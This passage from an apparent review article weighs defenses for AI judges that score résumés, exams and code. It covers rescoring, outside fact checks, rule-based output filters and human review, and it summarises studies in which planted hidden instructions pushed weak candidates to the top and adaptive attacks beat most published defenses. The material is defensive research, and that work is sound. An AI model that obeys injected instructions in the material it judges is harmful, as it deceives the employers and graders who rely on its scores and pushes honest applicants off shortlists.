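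The operator needs a second call only for submissions that pass the first time, so the method at most doubles the number of calls. Its main limit is that it needs a known correct answer, which exists for exam questions but not for résumés or proposals. An employer could try rescoring a résumé against an unrelated job, which might reveal an order to approve the candidate. This wouldn't reveal a hidden list of relevant skills, because the list would raise the score only for the right job.

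### Checking facts and verdicts outside the judge

All the defenses so far leave the judge relying on what the contestant wrote, so none of them stops a lie stated openly. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend supplementing the judge with fact checks, symbolic verification and, for programming tasks, code execution, but they don't test these measures. In the simulated second-hand market, inspection by buyers would have removed nearly all the gain from cheating. An employer can similarly confirm an applicant's degrees and past jobs.

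The strongest evidence for checks outside the model comes from a different task, stopping a model from revealing secrets in its prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defenses against an attacker that adjusted its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a separate program that checked the model's output against fixed rules let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying such defenses.

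This success doesn't transfer directly to judging. A program can recognize a leaked password, but an undeserved score of 9 looks the same as a deserved one. To tell them apart, the program would need other information to compare, such as a university's record of who graduated.

Such checks take time, so employers usually wait until they have a few finalists. That protects the final choice but not the honest applicants whom a liar pushed off the shortlist. To help them, the employer would have to reconsider the rejected applicants each time a finalist fails the check. These checks, too, can raise false alarms, for instance when a former employer has closed and nobody can confirm the job.

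Human reviewers also have limited time and must choose which cases to check. Checking cases near the cutoff makes sense for length bias, framing effects and random error, which mostly move a submission by a small amount. But planted instructions can move it much further. In the ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues, these instructions often lifted weaker candidates to the top of DeepSeek's list, where a reviewer checking only borderline cases would miss them.

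People are also least reliable on borderline cases. The three raters in the study by Mu and colleagues had experience hiring for software or machine-learning jobs, but they agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 25 of 61 pairings. In 19 of those 25, they all rejected the candidate. The models accepted 5% of these clearly unsuitable candidates without an attack and 42% with one. A recruiter who read the résumés at the top of the list would probably catch most such cases, even without seeing any hidden text. An employer should therefore review some of the highest scorers as well as the borderline cases, preferably before the recruiter sees the score.

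### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most of these tests used attacks that the researchers had chosen before the defense was in place. Suppose a defense blocks 98 attacks from a list of 100. That is an excellent result if contestants pick from the list at random, but a contestant who can test the defense will use one of the two attacks that work, or a better one from outside the list if one is available. The average over the list is therefore almost no help in predicting how well the defense will work against this contestant.

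In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defenses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. Similarly, in the tests of working code-review products, stock claims of safety gave attackers no reliable advantage, but adapted submissions nearly always passed until the researchers hid the author's text.

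A detector's usefulness depends on who is trying to defeat it. A detector for crude hidden text is worth having against job applicants, who rarely get a second try, even if an expert could defeat it. A coding agent that can resubmit its work is much closer to the attacker in adaptive tests. Applicants may also get more chances to practice. Zhang and colleagues have published the code of both hireEZ detectors, so other researchers can run stricter tests, but attackers can also test against them.

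The table lists the route of influence that each defense addresses and the kind of attacker it has faced.

| Defense | Route of influence | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the page with the extracted text | Hidden instructions and hidden data | No, only résumés from real applicants |
| Filters and markers (ResumeShield) | Instruction injection and hidden data | Partly: reworded attacks aimed at its filter, with a simulated judge |
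| Standardizing grant proposals | Hidden text and some visible instructions | No test of any kind |
| Warnings in the prompt | Instruction injection and some hidden data | No |
| Fine-tuning | Instruction injection and some hidden data | No |
| Committees of different models | Instruction injection and biases that the members don't share | Partly: attacks adapted to a single judge |
| Rescoring against a false answer | Submissions that pass whatever the right answer is | No, one simple attack |
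| Verifying facts | False claims, whether hidden or visible | No test with a judge |
| Human review near the cutoff | Presentation and other small effects on the score | No test with a judge |
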